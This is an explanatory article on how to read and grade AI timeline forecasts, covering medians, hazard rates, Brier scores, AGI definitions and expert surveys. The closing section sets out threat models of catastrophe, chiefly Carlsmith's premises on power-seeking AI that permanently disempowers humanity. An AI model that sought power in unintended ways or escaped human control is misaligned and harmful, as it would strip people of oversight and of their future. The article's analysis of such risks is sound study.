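# How to judge past forecasts of AI dates, and how forecasts of capability differ from predictions of catastrophe

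## What a forecast of an AI date states

Forecasts about artificial intelligence are claims about what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. Researchers have made them since the field began in the 1950s, and company executives and specialist forecasting groups now publish them too. Some concern a capability threshold, a defined level of ability such as doing all the coding work of a leading AI company. Others concern a catastrophe, meaning mass death, extinction or permanent loss of human control. People often confuse the two, and they often declare a forecast right or wrong long before its date arrives.

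Checking such a claim starts with what the forecaster committed to. A timeline forecast gives the probability that a development will have happened by each of several dates, and forecasters rarely commit to a single year. Here is an invented forecast, made at the start of 2026, for a well-defined AI event.

| Year | Chance that the event happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year | Chance for that year if it has not happened before |
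|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 15% | 23% | 16% |
| 2028 | 12% | 35% | 16% |
| 2029 | 9% | 44% | 14% |
| 2030 | 8% | 52% | 14% |
| Later or never | 48% | | |

### Reading the dates

The modal year, the single year the forecaster thinks most likely, is 2027, though the probability that the event happens that year is only 15%. The median year, by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, is 2030. The cumulative probability is 44% at the end of 2029 and passes 50% during 2030. The same forecaster can therefore honestly answer either "2027" or "2030", depending on whether the question asks for the most likely year or the median.

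The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates a forecaster's median date from the most likely date (the mode) in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. While the group was writing AI 2027, its scenario of very fast progress, member Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028. His modal prediction remained 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which a co-author of the scenario wrote.

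The table also gives a 92% chance that nothing happens by the end of 2026. An empty 2026 is what this forecaster expects.

The last column holds the hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. Of 100 imagined futures, 92 reach the start of 2027 without the event, and it happens during 2027 in 15 of those. The hazard rate for 2027 is therefore 15/92, or about 16%. After 2027, the chance assigned to each year drops from 15% to 8%, but mostly because fewer futures remain in which the event has yet to happen, so the hazard rate hardly falls. On this forecast, someone who reaches 2030 without the event should be nearly as alert to it as in 2027.

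The same calculation works on published numbers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put about 60% on automated AI research and development by the end of 2028. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect the event in 2026. If the chance for 2026 is close to zero, there is about a 70% chance that the event has not happened by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance that it happens in 2028, so the hazard rate for 2028 is about 43% (30/70). Clark does not expect that rate to continue after 2028. He thinks a miss by then would reveal "some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm", so it would change his view of the technology as well as push back his date.

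The mean date of a forecast is much less useful than the median, and often it does not exist. A mean requires a date for every case, and "never" has none. Treating "never" as infinitely far away makes the mean infinite, even if "never" has only a 1% chance. Leaving those cases out gives a mean only for the futures in which the event happens, which answers a different question. Even if the whole 48% in the last row means "later" and none of it "never", the mean depends heavily on how late those dates are. The median is 2030 in either case, but the mean is about 2034 if the later dates average 2040 and in the early 2060s if they average 2100.

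A large remainder like this is normal. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that this would happen by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. He had lowered both from their model's 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident. The remaining 20% covers both a later date and never, and we can't tell from his two figures how he would divide it.

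### Forecasts, scenarios, conditions, goals and warnings

Many statements called predictions of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) are not based on a probability distribution over dates. Readers can usually tell from the wording what the speaker has committed to.

Clark's statement "If you had to push me for a 2027 probability, I'd say 30%" is a **probability forecast**. It has an event, a period and a number, and a reader can compare it with his other forecasts to see how accurate he is.

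A **scenario** is one detailed story of how events could go, told without claiming that the whole story is probable. Astral Codex Ten's description of AI 2027 includes the sentence "Humanity starts colonizing space at the very end of the 2020s / early 2030s." The same post suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case that the team did not feel safe ruling out, though the sentence looks like a flat prediction on its own. Eli Lifland, another writer of AI 2027, explained in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the main points, but had to fill in many details that it knew to be individually unlikely, such as the exact goals of the AI.

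Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but less probable. Suppose a story that places the invented event in 2027 has a 15% chance of being right. If it adds two further details, each with a 50% chance given what came before, the chance that the full story is right falls below 4%. One wrong detail is therefore only weak evidence against a forecast. The same is true of a right detail as evidence in its favor, unless rival forecasters had thought that detail unlikely.

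A **conditional forecast** is a probability that holds only if a stated condition is met. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff, "will likely arrive at some point in 2027 (assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown)". If governments or companies deliberately slow development substantially, the forecast no longer applies, so it would not be wrong if no such AI arrived in 2027.

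To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a reader needs the chance that the condition holds and the chance of the event if it doesn't. Suppose the invented forecast assumes no slowdown, and its author gives a slowdown a 30% chance and the event a 2% chance by the end of 2027 if there is one. The unconditional chance by that date is then 0.7 × 23% + 0.3 × 2%, or about 17%, rather than the 23% in the table.

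Forecasters can be vague about whether their dates allow for slowdowns. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the group's supplementary material had implied such an allowance, while some members were assuming there would be no slowdowns. From August 2026, the group's forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. This makes it clearer what the forecasts mean, but they are harder to grade. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). Somebody will have to decide whether such a pause breaks the condition, preferably before the outcome is known.

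Companies also announce dates they are aiming for. On a livestream in October 2025, someone asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, when AGI would happen, and he replied, "Our goal is by March 2028 to have a true automated AI researcher" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). This is a **stated goal**, meaning something the company is trying to do by a given date. It is some evidence about what will happen, because the company controls a great deal of money and hardware. But a manager may well choose a target that the team has a 30% chance of hitting, and Altman conceded that OpenAI might fail completely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the same plan, and a journalist at The Information nonetheless described it as a "very specific prediction".

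The last kind is a **warning**, a claim that something could happen. Clark's essay also contains one: "Alignment techniques that work today may break under recursive self-improvement". (Alignment techniques are methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend; recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI.) He attaches no number to it, and no outcome could prove it false, because even if the techniques kept working, they might have broken.

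Adding an adjective helps only a little. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, calls it "a realistic possibility, although unlikely" that humanity could effectively lose control of its future during 2027. One reader might take that as 2% and another as 20%. A forecast can also give dates without a probability. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports a range of two to three years from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, but no probability. It also reports his acknowledgement that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously. That is a reasonable aim, since even a 2% chance of disaster may well deserve an urgent warning, but it means that the urgency of a warning is weak evidence of how probable the disaster is.

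### Resolution and scoring

Before anyone can score a forecast, someone has to decide, by criteria written beforehand, whether the event happened. Forecasters call this decision **resolution**. The criteria need to cover what counts as the event, the deadline, and who decides.

Investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* with predictions for the following twelve months and grades them himself a year later, which few people in the field do. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (the Korean title asks whether the "AGI 2027" prediction will be graded), reports that in the latest results, two of ten predictions were right, five partly right and three wrong. To count as right, a prediction with several parts had to meet all of them. The last of the nine new predictions is just "AGI 2027", and Lee points out that it can't be graded because the report doesn't define AGI.

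Even a carefully worded forecast can be ambiguous about the event it predicts. Near the start of his essay, Clark describes the event as a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor, and near the end as a frontier model that is able to train its successor. A small model that trained a slightly better small model might meet the first description but would not meet the second. Clark expects demonstrations with smaller models to come sooner, so the outcome of a bet could depend on which description is used.

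Whether a forecast came true can also depend on who judges it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met an earlier goal of an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In its data, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with "under human direction", but an outside judge with a stricter idea of an intern might have decided that OpenAI had not met the goal.

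**Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events once they have resolved. Events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters were among the first to check this. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained 7% of the time when forecasters had given rain a probability below 20%, and only half the time when they had given it 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but they greatly overestimated the chance of rain when they thought it likely.

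Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, also wanted a score that nobody could improve by reporting something other than an honest opinion. The **Brier score** for a yes-or-no event is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. For a set of forecasts one takes the average, as University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. (Brier's own version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large.)

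The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is p but reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q equals p, so reporting anything else makes the expected score worse.

If 2026 passes without the event in the invented forecast, the forecaster who gave 8% scores 0.08² = 0.0064, and a rival who gave 1% scores 0.01² = 0.0001. The rival's lower score is better, but it doesn't by itself show that the rival understood AI better.

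A single result cannot show which of two forecasters is better calibrated. Suppose one forecaster gives 8% and a rival gives 1% to each of 100 separate events, and 8% is exactly right. About 92 of the events don't happen, and the rival scores better on each of those. The 8% forecaster scores better on the other eight, with a Brier score of 0.8464 against 0.9801 (lower is better), and has the better average over all 100, at 0.0736 against 0.0785. If only one of the 100 events had happened, the rival would have had the better average, at 0.0099 against 0.0148. Telling these two cases apart takes many resolved forecasts, and the arrival of a given AI capability is a single event.

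### Weighing an observation between two forecasts

Scores rank forecasters after the fact. For deciding how far a new observation should shift one's confidence from one view to another, the tool is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The **likelihood ratio** is how probable an observation was on one view divided by how probable it was on a rival view.

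A commuter at a bus stop thinks there is a 10% chance that the drivers are on strike, which is odds of 1 to 9. Ten minutes pass with no bus. A wait that long is certain during a strike and happens 20% of the time on a normal day, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.2, or 5. The odds of a strike become 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. At a country stop, the same wait happens on 90% of normal days, so it is much weaker evidence of a strike. The ratio there is only about 1.1, and the probability rises from 10% to 11%.

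One of the two AI forecasters gave a 99% probability that the forecast AI would not arrive in 2026, and the other gave 92%. Its absence that year would be only weak evidence for the first forecaster over the second, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.08.

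## Which capability the date is for

Comparing two forecasters' scores, or using an observation to judge between their views, makes sense only if both are predicting the same event. AGI forecasters often aren't. One may use "AGI" to mean a program that passes for a person in conversation, while another uses it to mean a machine that could do every job, including surgery.

### Definitions and dates

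AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about two thresholds since 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) define **high-level machine intelligence** as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They tell respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone uses them for it. **Full automation of labor** applies the same standard to whole jobs, and is reached when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people.

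Both thresholds are very high. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out that "every task" includes physical as well as intellectual work, and that doing most tasks would not be enough. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses the same initials, HLMI, for a lower threshold. It defines "human-level machine intelligence" as the point when machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines that beat the median worker at 95 out of 100 such tasks would meet this definition but could still be far from meeting the AI Impacts one.

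Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events, defines its thresholds by lists of tests. Its "weakly general AI" is a single system that can do four things:

- pass a typed Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human by conversation
- score 90% on sentences in which only common sense settles what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam
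- explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game from 1984, after less than 100 hours of play

Its "first general AI system" must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who try to expose it as a machine, assemble a model car from instructions, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects and solve job-interview programming problems. Both questions ask when somebody will publicly announce such a system.

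The AI Futures Project uses two thresholds that are closer to the work of AI companies. One is the automated coder, which in Brendan Halstead's forecast is a system that a company would choose over its human engineers. The other is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group defines AGI this way.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AGI counts as having arrived once most of the panel agrees that it exists.

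The newest forecast dates from AI Impacts come from 1,580 researchers who answered its survey in December 2024. The project released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the months of the survey and the release. The Metaculus dates come from the site's own list of AGI questions as of July 2026.

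| Threshold | What counts | Who forecast it, and when | When the chance reaches 50% | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | One system passes four tests of conversation, language, school mathematics and a video game | About 1,800 Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 | None |
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its software engineers than AI coding | Brendan Halstead, 2026 | Before 2030 (60% by January 2030) | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
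| Top-expert-dominating AI | Matches the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, January 2026 | December 2030 (Kokotajlo), January 2035 (Lifland) | Unclear whether the dates allow for slowdowns |
| First general AI system | One system passes a hard Turing test, builds a model car, and passes exams and coding tests | About 1,900 Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 | None |
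| High-level machine intelligence | Every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AGI | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's panel, April–May 2026 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
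| Full automation of labor | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 | None stated |

The researchers answered nearly two years before their results came out, so their dates are older than they look. The AI Futures Project's January medians are probably out of date too, because its later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts a superhuman AI researcher, a threshold between its other two, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

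### The AI Impacts surveys

The surveys are the best evidence of how much wording matters, because Grace and colleagues asked random subsets of the same researchers different questions. In 2023 they invited about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and the project paid people to take part. In total, 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. Of these, 1,714 answered about high-level machine intelligence and 774 about full automation of labor.

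Each respondent gave three points on a timeline, such as the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's points and then averaged the curves. The survey's date is the year in which the averaged curve passes 50%, which may differ from a typical researcher's answer. If half the respondents were sure of a date in the 2030s and the other half were sure of a date in the 2080s, the averaged curve would stay at 50% from 2040 to 2080, although no respondent expected the capability to arrive in those years.

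| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last column is odd. In 2023 the researchers expected machines to be able to do every job 69 years after they could do every task better than people. But a job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, or nearly every one. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in the 2016 survey, and every survey since has found one.

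Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about jobs came after several others on particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that the word "occupation" may have made people think of physical work, or of when employers would adopt the machines, even though the instructions were to disregard adoption.

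The assumption about science can hardly explain the 69-year gap by itself, unless researchers expect a very severe disruption. Thinking about particular jobs may well matter more, because someone who has just pictured a robot surgeon thinks of the obstacles more concretely than someone asked about "every task".

Researchers in the survey also estimated how far their own field had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. Extending those rates forward gave a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years they gave for every task and far from the 93 they gave for every job. This rough check favors the earlier date, but only weakly, because AI could reach human level in one field long before it did so in all of them.

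The form of the answer also affects the date, even for the same population and event. Half the respondents in 2023 said how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach set levels, and their 50% date was 17 years away, or about 2040. The other half gave the chance for set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and their 50% date was 34 years away, or about 2057. The published date of 2047 gives both forms equal weight, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

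It is also unclear whether the choice of respondents makes the forecast dates earlier or later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. According to Portfolio, though, the 2024 survey probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. Only 10% of the people invited that year replied. In 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond than others and expected high-level machine intelligence earlier, so a fuller sample would probably have given an earlier date. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

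### Definitions or disagreement

The dates run from 2028 to 2050, excluding those for full automation of labor. When the same people give different dates for different thresholds, the difference comes from the definitions, but people who give different dates for similar thresholds disagree about AI.

Metaculus's two dates are four years apart, and similar numbers of people produced them. Lifland's dates are also close together. *2025 in AI predictions*, which collects forecasts and grades those that have come due, includes a run of the AI Futures Project's model with his median settings. That run reaches an automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence, far beyond any human expert, in July 2034. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up AI research think one threshold will follow another quickly, so the choice of definition moves their dates by only a few years.

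The disagreement between groups is larger. The institute's superforecasters give 2047, 12 years later than Lifland's median, and its experts give 2050, 19 years later than Kokotajlo's. Going by the definitions, the institute's dates should be about the same as the AI Futures Project's or earlier. The project's milestone is matching the best experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is roughly as hard as the institute's milestone of beating the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job, and perhaps harder.

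Some of that could be a delay in recognition, because most of the panel has to agree that AGI exists. But the panel's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes the date earlier than it would be without that condition. The median panelist gives AGI before 2100 an 80% chance. If we treat the panel as a single forecaster, its overall chance of AGI reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which happens some time after 2050.

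The dates for high-level machine intelligence and AGI also seem to be in the wrong order. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work, which makes it harder to achieve than the institute's AGI, yet the researchers expect it eight years before the panel's experts expect AGI. So definitions explain perhaps four or five of the years between 2028 and 2050, and most of the rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Definitions can matter far more for people who expect slower progress, as the 56 years between the researchers' two dates suggest.

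### Ninety percent of the code

Even a prediction with a number and a deadline can leave the capability unclear. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. Amodei added that AI might be writing essentially all of the code by about March 2026, according to *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analysis Ryan Greenblatt wrote in late 2025 for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

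Amodei did not define "the code". He could have meant all code written anywhere, code at the leading AI companies, or code at Anthropic. It also matters whether the count includes throwaway scripts or only code that engineers accept into a company's shared codebase. Greenblatt thought AI probably wrote most of the code Anthropic accepted and an even larger share of its throwaway scripts.

The prediction was wrong on the broad readings, and probably wrong about Anthropic's accepted code too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude's share of that code at over 80% in May 2026, eight months after the deadline, so the share is unlikely to have reached 90% by September 2025. But it had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Amodei was right that it would rise very fast, and someone who had expected it to stay below 20% would have been further off.

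*2025 in AI predictions* grades the claim "False in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines of code as a measure. Greenblatt also considers it a poor measure, noting that Anthropic's employees reported a speedup of only 20–40% from Claude when it was writing much of their code.

Suppose an engineer spends 30% of her time writing code and the rest deciding what to build, finding faults and talking to colleagues. If AI does 90% of the coding and she spends no extra time checking it, work that took her 100 hours now takes 73, so she can do about 37% more in the same time. Amodei's prediction could therefore have come true exactly as worded without programmers becoming anywhere near ten times as productive.

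### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic has also made an official forecast of something much closer to AGI. In March 2025 it told the White House's science office that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". These systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface a person uses for digital work, and independently carry out tasks lasting hours, days or even weeks. Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* adds that millions of copies could run at once, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

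It isn't obvious how anyone would establish that a machine exceeds a Nobel Prize winner. Greenblatt replaced the comparison with three kinds of work that such a system should be able to do:

- AI research and development, with practically no human help
- practically all the scientific research that people could do remotely at any one company or laboratory, in most of the relevant fields
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people could do remotely

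He counts the prediction as clearly false if AI is obviously unable to do any of the three by the start of July 2027. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

His test makes it easier to tell that the prediction failed than that it succeeded. If AI could run AI research by itself in July 2027 but still failed at most office jobs, the prediction would be neither clearly false nor clearly true. Outsiders might also have to wait to judge it if a company kept its best system to itself.

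Anthropic's phrase "we expect" also has no probability attached. Greenblatt supposes that it meant about 50%, and he put the probability of a miss at 94%. If he is right about what Anthropic meant, a miss would favor his view by a likelihood ratio of only 1.9 (94/50), while the capability arriving on time would favor Anthropic's view by a ratio of about 8 (50/6).

As of October 2026, the prediction is still open. Greenblatt worked out what progress would have to look like for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. By March 2026, AI would succeed more often than not at tasks that take an engineer at an AI company a day. By June it would do the same on two-week tasks, and by September on tasks that take many months. Research engineers would by then be working about five times as fast as they would without AI.

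To check this, Greenblatt suggested halving the time horizons published by METR, an organization that estimates the length of task an AI system can complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March. Half of that is one working day, so by Greenblatt's conversion AI reached the March marker. He had used METR's trend as an argument against powerful AI by early 2027, because the trend would not reach 16 hours until the end of 2026. Progress on METR's tasks has since been faster than that trend.

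METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so they can't show whether AI reached the June and September markers. Other evidence suggests that it didn't. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. That is far from working with practically no human help. OpenAI's automated research intern also still needed frequent human help.

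The forecast of Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, is another reason for doubt. In September 2025 he confirmed that Anthropic still held something like its original view. But he later gave automated AI research a 30% chance for the whole of 2027, so the chance that it arrives by July must be lower. If powerful AI requires automated research, as Greenblatt assumes, Clark no longer thinks the company's prediction is likely to come true.

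### GPT-6 Astra and the word "AGI"

In September 2026 the argument moved from when AGI would arrive to whether it already had. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Much of the dispute concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve.

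In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for the model. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other models and says it is not claiming Astra is AGI. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims, disputed that Astra was AGI.

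Which score counts depends on whether an AGI may use software designed for it. People use notebooks, so help with memory isn't obviously cheating, though it makes comparisons with other models less fair. Even if everyone accepted the 99.9% score, it would not establish that AGI had arrived under any definition in the table. None of them includes ARC-AGI-3, and solving unfamiliar games doesn't show that a system can do a surgeon's work or outperform most accountants.

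AI researchers disagree about this too. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 of them, defining AGI as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The percentages are rough because this was a small poll by a media company. Still, the respondents disagreed even though they could all see what AI systems could do at the time, and about a fifth of them would count a forecast of AGI by 2026 as correct.

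### Fixed criteria and their limits

Criteria written in advance make this kind of dispute much less likely, because they keep forecasters from later claiming they meant something easier and critics from claiming they meant something harder. People who disagree about much else can then agree on who won a bet. *2025 in AI predictions* argues that spelling predictions out is especially important now that "AGI" has become a less useful term.

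The usual objection is that an AI can meet the criteria without having the ability they are meant to test. A student who does well on the SAT can probably learn many other things, but a machine might get the same score by training on thousands of similar exams. Metaculus tried to prevent this by allowing fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. A model trained on much of the internet probably could not satisfy that rule, however good it was at mathematics.

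A list of tests can also be too strict. One system has to pass all of Metaculus's tests, so the date depends on the one that takes longest to pass. A machine that did the work of a research mathematician would still not be "weakly general" if nobody had taught it to play Montezuma's Revenge. A commenter on AI Impacts's 2023 survey results had a more serious worry, that AI could kill everyone before anyone had seen it reach either of the survey's thresholds.

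Asking whether most of a panel agrees that AGI exists lets the judges consider things that no list anticipated. But forecasters then have to predict the judges' opinions as well as the technology, and readers can easily confuse the two. For another of the institute's questions, panelists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a probability and changed its wording after criticism, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* on the Effective Altruism Forum. A predicted share is very different from a probability. If everyone were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

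Forecasters can combine the two approaches by writing several criteria for one threshold and naming someone in advance to decide cases the criteria don't cover. Greenblatt partly did this for Anthropic's prediction with his three kinds of work, but he named no judge, and July 2027 is only nine months away.

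## How a prediction of catastrophe differs from a forecast of capability

Even if everyone agreed in July 2027 that Anthropic's powerful AI had arrived, nobody could tell from that alone whether it would cause a disaster. A capability forecast comes true as soon as the capability exists. For a catastrophe, several more things have to happen, and people may be able to prevent each of them:

1. A company or government builds a system with a dangerous capability.
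2. Somebody puts the system to use, or steals it.
3. The system does harm that nobody intended, or people use it to do harm.
4. Defences fail, so nobody stops the harm while it is still small.
5. The harm becomes irreversible.

Suppose a gang steals an AI that is very good at hacking and uses it to shut down a country's hospitals and power stations. Thousands of people might die before engineers restored the power. The first four steps would have happened, but the country would recover, so the prediction that AI will permanently ruin humanity's prospects would not have come true.

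Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out a similar chain and argue that each step needs its own evidence. They distinguish three outcomes: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. People could lose that influence without a sudden disaster, by handing decisions to AI systems until they had no realistic way to take them back.

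### Putting a date on a catastrophe

The chance of a catastrophe by a given year depends on when the capability arrives and on how much time is left for things to go wrong:

chance of catastrophe by year T = the sum, over every year t up to T, of (chance that the capability arrives in year t) × (chance of disaster by T if it arrives in year t)

The earlier invented forecast gives a 52% chance that the event happens by the end of 2030. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1% by the end of the year the event happens and grows by two percentage points in each later year.

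| Arrival year | Chance of arrival that year | Chance of disaster by the end of 2030 after that arrival | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 9% | 0.72% |
| 2027 | 15% | 7% | 1.05% |
| 2028 | 12% | 5% | 0.60% |
| 2029 | 9% | 3% | 0.27% |
| 2030 | 8% | 1% | 0.08% |
| Total | 52% | | 2.7% |

This forecaster thinks the capability will probably arrive by 2030 and puts the chance of a catastrophe by then at less than 3%. Another forecaster could agree with every arrival date but think a catastrophe ten times as likely. The arrival of the capability would not show which of them was right about the danger.

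Delay affects forecasts of capability and predictions of catastrophe differently. If every arrival date moves back a year, the chance of arrival by 2030 falls from 52% to 44%, and the chance of catastrophe by 2030 falls by about a third, to 1.8%. The chance that a catastrophe *ever* happens stays about the same, unless people use the extra year to make AI safer.

The sum leaves out disasters caused by AI below the threshold. A forecaster who worries about terrorists using weaker systems would have to add those separately.

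### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put numbers on one such chain while working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that, by 2070, a certain kind of AI system would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking. They also make plans and understand how gaining power would help carry them out.

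| Premise (by 2070) | Chance if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
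| This grows until practically all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Only the first premise is a timeline forecast. Setting it to 100% raises the total from 5.1% to 7.9%, so someone who was certain the systems were coming but accepted Carlsmith's other numbers would still give a 92% chance of avoiding this catastrophe. Raising either of the 40% premises to 100% would bring the total to nearly 13%. Disagreement about how hard the systems are to control, or how far a failure would spread, can therefore change the total more than disagreement about the timeline.

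This calculation assumes that an earlier arrival would not affect the other premises. It probably would, because researchers would have less time to learn how to control the systems, and more years would remain before 2070 in which something could go wrong.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10%. Earlier dates alone can't explain the increase, because even certainty about the first premise would give only 7.9%, or just under 10% with the one or two percentage points he adds for routes to catastrophe that don't fit his premises. He must also have raised his probability for at least one later premise.

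Carlsmith warned readers not to rely heavily on any of these numbers. When he entered low and high values that he found plausible, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also bias the answer downward, because people hesitate to write 98% even when they should. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises, with chances of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this check is weak because he was already used to the first answer.

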